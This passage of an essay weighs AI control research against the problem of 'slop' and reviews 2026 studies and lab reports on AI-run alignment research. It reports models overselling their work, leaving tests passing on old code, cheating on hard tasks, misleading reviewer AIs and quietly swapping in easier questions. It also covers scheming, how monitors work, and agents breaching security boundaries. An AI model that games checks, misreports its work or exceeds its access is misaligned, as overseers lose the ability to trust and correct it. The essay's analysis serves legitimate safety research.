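Wentworth answered that technical research can make a large difference even to management problems. When people understand a field well, as they do electrical engineering, companies can coordinate around the knowledge, officials can base rules on it, and mediocre researchers can work without confusing themselves. The critic was not persuaded that this would help with a leader who never asks for safety research. Wentworth accepted that some other kinds of safety research have the same weaknesses as control, but left that discussion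 for another time. His essay therefore gives reasons to value control research less, but doesn't show which existing field its researchers should move to.

Someone else put it to Shlegeris that if Redwood succeeded in getting useful research out of AIs, companies would use the same methods to build superintelligence faster, and safety research might fall even further behind. Shlegeris said this objection counts against almost anything that gives AI developers more options, though he added that this didn't make it wrong. He still thought that developing methods to get more useful work from AI for a given level of danger was a good bet. Another participant noted that methods for getting work out of scheming AIs speed up work on superintelligence only where those AIs would otherwise have sabotaged it. The objection applies more strongly to methods for reducing slop, such as Demski's.

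### What Greenblatt found in 2026

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, described a problem much like slop in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He drew mostly on his work with Anthropic's AI models Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which he often ran unsupervised for long periods on difficult tasks. He found that the models oversold their work, played down problems, and reported that they had finished when they clearly hadn't.

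In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that it could be interrupted while running. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and tested nothing. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its summary, the model described the old versions as kept for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the change, it said it had not.

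On very hard tasks without clean automatic scoring, Opus 4.6 often cheated, and on some kinds of task it did so well over half the time. Greenblatt once had an AI combine several solutions to a problem, one of which had scored well by blatantly cheating. He wasted time refining the result before he asked the AI about cheating, which it then disclosed immediately. Using a second AI as a reviewer helped, but the first AI's write-up sometimes misled the reviewer, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated could also get better reviews than runs that had made more progress.

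Greenblatt blames training that rewards work for looking good on tasks that are hard to grade, as Wentworth does, and does not think the models were sabotaging him. He expects "Slopolis", a world in which even very capable AIs do poor work that looks good wherever checking is hard. At the start of 2025 he thought blatant cheating, usually easy to spot afterwards, was more likely. He now calls his worry "pretty similar" to Wentworth's, though he is more hopeful about remedies and about some people at AI companies noticing the problem.

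Greenblatt, one of control's main proponents, has moved substantially towards Wentworth's diagnosis without giving up on control. He expects to worry much more about scheming if AIs begin to reason in forms that people can't read, which he thinks will probably happen before AIs fully automate AI research.

The faults Greenblatt found were also much easier to detect than the ones in Wentworth's scenario, and he could often confirm them with one direct question. He gave a 70% chance that the same behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where even human experts disagree about what is good.

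A commenter on the post explained why such an improvement might not be reassuring. Some AIs do bad alignment research because they aren't really trying, which people can see in everyday use, but others may try hard and not be good enough. If companies fix the lack of effort, their AIs will seem well aligned but may still produce flawed solutions that look right to people and to the AIs themselves. Asking such an AI whether anything is wrong with its work won't help, because it doesn't know. Greenblatt admitted that he often couldn't tell lack of effort from lack of ability in his own examples.

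Greenblatt's post describes one person's experience in detail but doesn't measure how often these faults occur. He said that his use of the models was unusual and probably made the faults more common. Anthropic had described both models as well aligned, and had announced a newer one, Claude Mythos Preview, as its best aligned yet. Greenblatt guessed from the published documents that it was somewhat better aligned, but not hugely.

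There was less agreement about scheming. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* said that current AIs don't strategically cover up their mistakes. Another cited experiments in which models had gamed their training, and was told that the experiments used unrealistic settings that made this abnormally easy. Fernandez saw only moderate evidence of scheming, but thought that the faults Greenblatt described would damage control research as well as alignment research. However, AI agents repeatedly took unauthorised actions in 2026, including breaching security boundaries, and control measures can stop such actions whether or not the AI is scheming.

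Greenblatt also suspects that slop and scheming may share a cause. Training may reward a model for gaming its tasks, while the company keeps only the models that behave well in ordinary use. A scheming AI would do well at both, because it has reason to game its training and to look good everywhere else. Other kinds of model would too, so this doesn't show that training will produce schemers. But if he is right, a company that removes the visible slop without fixing the training that produced it could end up selecting for schemers.

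## Whether people can still direct research that AIs carry out

People can direct research by choosing the questions, judging the answers, and deciding when the answers justify building a stronger system. In Wentworth's failure story, the laboratory's staff seem to do all three. But if they can't tell good work from slop, they control only the choice of questions.

People might lose the ability to direct AI-run research without noticing. Suppose that one in ten of the AI's safety proposals would work. If reviewers accept 90% of the working proposals and 10% of the others, half of what they accept will work. If they accept 90% of both, only a tenth of what they accept will work, which is no better than picking proposals at random. These reviewers would still read everything and reject some of it, so they would probably feel in charge. Their approval then becomes the reason for building a stronger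 AI system. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish this from a case in which a laboratory knows it has failed to find a solution and so has a reason to stop.

### Handing over before alignment is solved

Some researchers expect people to deliberately stop judging the answers, in a handoff that would let AIs do and judge the safety research without relying on human checks. In a LessWrong discussion in February 2025, Wentworth said a full handoff should not happen until somebody has solved the alignment of superintelligence, because handing over earlier is "how you die to slop". He expects the basic design of AI to change before superintelligence arrives, so people must learn a lot about which results will survive such a change before they can tell whether an AI's research will.

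Wentworth's opponent in the thread doubted that AIs would need a new design before they could replace people at all cognitive tasks. The opponent also thought that people could decide whether to hand over to an AI by examining its judgement on other matters, without checking whether a particular piece of alignment research would generalise. In the opponent's view, the AI might find a route to safety that didn't depend on alignment research at all. This argument assumes that good judgement carries over from work people can check to work they can't. Wentworth rejects that assumption when others appeal to AI's successes in physics.

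The opponent then asked whether handing over to aliens, or to another group of humans, would also be fatal. Wentworth answered, "Aliens kill you due to slop, humans depend on the details." To hand over safely, he said, people must deal with slop and align an AI so robustly that its more powerful descendants also stay aligned. He considers these problems the core of aligning superintelligence, so anyone able to hand over safely would already have solved the hard part of alignment.

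The answer about humans is a concession, because if handing over to some humans would be acceptable, a full solution isn't always necessary. Nobody has a full theory of how to keep another group of people, or their descendants, trustworthy. Wentworth did not say which details matter. People's long experience of how other people go wrong presumably helps, and they have much less experience of AIs.

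The opponent estimated that careful, laborious use of present methods could bring the risk from handing over to superintelligence down to perhaps 25%, and was open to arguments for a much lower figure. Wentworth couldn't think of a present alignment technique that would plausibly work on an AI far beyond human ability. The opponent replied that developers could deliberately keep building AI with deep learning so that existing tools still applied, even if another design would be more competitive. Wentworth agreed that somebody could try this but thought it very unlikely to happen. The more hopeful view therefore depends on people keeping firm control over which stronger system gets built, even at a commercial disadvantage.

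### Handing over to AIs that are not superintelligent

In a comment under Wentworth's January 2025 essay, a defender of control proposed a more modest handoff. People would hand over only to AIs that were trustworthy and able to replace every human working on safety, but not superintelligent. These AIs would have to pursue people's interests on hard, open-ended tasks without conspiring against them, work competently, and be wise. The defender thought researchers could make this substantially more likely without inventing new research agendas. Redwood's researchers also urged laboratories not to build wildly superintelligent AI as long as weaker AI could solve the critical problems.

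This requires less of human judgement than Wentworth's original scenario, because people would be assessing an AI near their own level and could test it. But they would still have to assess its competence and wisdom on open-ended work, where slop is hardest to spot. One critic agreed that the modest target made things much better, but was still nervous about trusting any AI enough to stop monitoring it. The critic noted that the approaches that seemed most likely to earn that trust also had the most unanswered research questions, with human brain emulation as the extreme case.

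Another participant wanted controlled AIs to assist with the safety team's existing agendas, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). This participant thought that control looked weaker if the AIs invented their own agendas, and said future researchers shouldn't just ask an AI to solve "alignment" and do what it says.

Someone replied that this might not be an option. If transformative AI arrives in five years and superintelligence five years later, few people in the field expect unaided humans to have methods ready in time, so the AIs would have to come up with new methods themselves. "Solve interpretability" is also hardly a narrower instruction than "solve alignment". I think the reply is right that a broad enough question gives little direction. A team that asks its AIs to solve interpretability leaves them to choose hundreds of smaller questions, and those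 choices will largely determine what the team learns.

### Starting with work that people can grade

In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer (2025) argues that people can train AIs to seek the truth on questions that people can grade and have no strong opinions about, then rely on the habit carrying over to questions people can't grade. Developers could test this by withholding everything written after 2020 and checking whether the AI rediscovers later results. Clymer accepts that the plan fails if the AI is badly misaligned from the start, for instance if it only wants high scores.

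A commenter objected that Clymer had treated slop as just bad work and overlooked how hard it is to detect. Clymer answered that AIs trained to look for subtle mistakes would be as good as humans at finding them. The test with withheld results would be valuable, but it can only cover discoveries that people have since confirmed.

Another commenter on Clymer's post pointed out that AIs can speed up research long before anybody should defer to them. Cheap, fast AIs that could do week-long machine-learning tasks, but had no interesting ideas, might speed up safety work five to ten times. A critic replied that such tasks would then have to make up more than 90% of the work. The arithmetic supports the critic, since research would go ten times as fast if AIs did 90% of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, but only twice as fast if AIs did half. How much speed people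 give up by coming up with the ideas themselves therefore depends on how much of alignment research consists of ideas, which the two commenters disagreed about.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes first automating the alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. People would then use the results to help automate conceptual research, which they can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. He aims for AIs as good as the best human experts, and people might still be able to check the work of such AIs.

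Experiments don't remove the need for conceptual judgement, though. In reply to Carlsmith, a commenter described two published figures, about one millisecond and about ten, for how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters. Repeating the experiments would probably have confirmed both. The commenter thought one experiment had measured something else, because a neurotransmitter can leave the gap between two nerve cells before any cell reabsorbs it. Carlsmith answered that further experiments could test this explanation once somebody had suggested it. The commenter worried about how to know whether an AI had left out many such suggestions.

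### Agents that could do the engineering but not the research

By 2026 researchers could test some of this. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took one central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other asked for a detector that warns when the data given to a model for tables has shifted. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. People who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a conference.

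The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault themselves. The reviewers still scored the two papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that the agents would get at least a weak acceptance.

The agents' first ideas resembled those the original authors had started with, but the agents dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. In the second project, the agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left before its original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called the conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. People had chosen the question, but the agent replaced it with an easier one. The substitution was obvious here,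 but it might not be in a laboratory that receives hundreds of such papers.

The agents also had an AI reviewer that saw only the finished draft. It never accepted a draft, and it found many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell whether the stricter AI reviewer recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

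This experiment used the right kind of work to test Wentworth's claim, because no automatic score could settle whether the papers were good. But it tested whether AIs could do the research, so it gives little evidence about whether people would miss their mistakes. The reviewers saw the flaws easily, but they had spent months on the same questions. Nobody judging a plan to align a superintelligence will have already solved that problem. A closer test would give a mix of sound and subtly flawed AI papers to experts who had not worked out the answer, then count how many of the flawed ones they accepted.

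These agents gave up their more marketable claims for negative results, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. This doesn't fit well with Wentworth's expectation that training will favour work that pleases its evaluators.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AIs had written them. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The team repeated the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, though Sol found a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had restricted that model's abilities in AI research.

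### Automated researchers with a score to improve

AIs did much better at alignment research when people gave them a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used the same Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five AIs worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They trained the model with each new method for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored it on three to five public benchmarks and disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

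The top-scoring method for each of the ten faults also improved the model on a benchmark the AIs had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the faults in nearly all the tests with Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours but could not test or revise their ideas. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, partly because the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

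They also started 30 runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the AIs chose their own direction. The human ideas gave no advantage. However, people had already chosen the questions in this experiment by picking the faults and the benchmarks, and the AIs chose only the methods, so the result doesn't show that people are no longer needed to choose the questions.

Chen and colleagues picked these tasks because benchmarks could show whether a method worked, and they warn that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. The experiment therefore doesn't test Wentworth's claim about such research. The results fit his forecast that AIs will do well where people can check the answers, and they are good evidence against the stronger claim that AIs can't do any useful alignment work.

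Even here, people have to judge whether a benchmark measures the right thing. In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues made the AIs look for more novel methods. The new methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the score the AIs were optimising, but the new method for sycophancy did worse in the Petri audits, which the optimised score alone would not have shown.

Monitoring detected cheating by the AIs in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 cases they resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and in eight they tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and reviewed the proposals, so the researcher and reviewer may have shared blind spots.

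The part closest to Wentworth's scenario used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% for alignment in a Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 had used that audit to choose the training data, so the 65% may overstate the improvement in behaviour that the audit doesn't cover, which a company would want to know about when deciding whether to build the next model.

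### What the laboratories report about their own research

AIs now do a large share of the work in the leading laboratories, which say that people still direct it. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for each day of human work. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

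Anthropic published comparable figures on 17 September. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic said that Claude worked fully autonomously in none of the areas it measured. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks it is heading for a future in which AI makes research far more efficient while humans keep "directional control". Human review of code had already become a bottleneck at the company.

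These figures show how often people are involved, but not how many mistakes they catch. OpenAI's interventions show that somebody was paying attention and that the agents often needed help. Anthropic screens every action by its agents before it happens, and a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 a week reach a human. As Mint describes it, this monitoring looks for threats and for bad behaviour that builds up across several agents. It would probably not flag an agent that reaches a wrong conclusion by permitted steps.

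Laboratories can still stop work. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models after its agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August it restricted work on its Astra model because early evidence suggested dangerous hacking ability. Both decisions followed warning signs that people could recognise, which slop would not produce. The August restrictions also had a limited effect on research as a whole. Over the following week, computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the work OpenAI analysed, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop.

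*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose mandatory safety rules. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to its own staff's. Outside evaluators would have less reason than the company to approve a convenient result, but they would still need to understand the research well enough to recognize errors. Slowing down would give them more time to do so.
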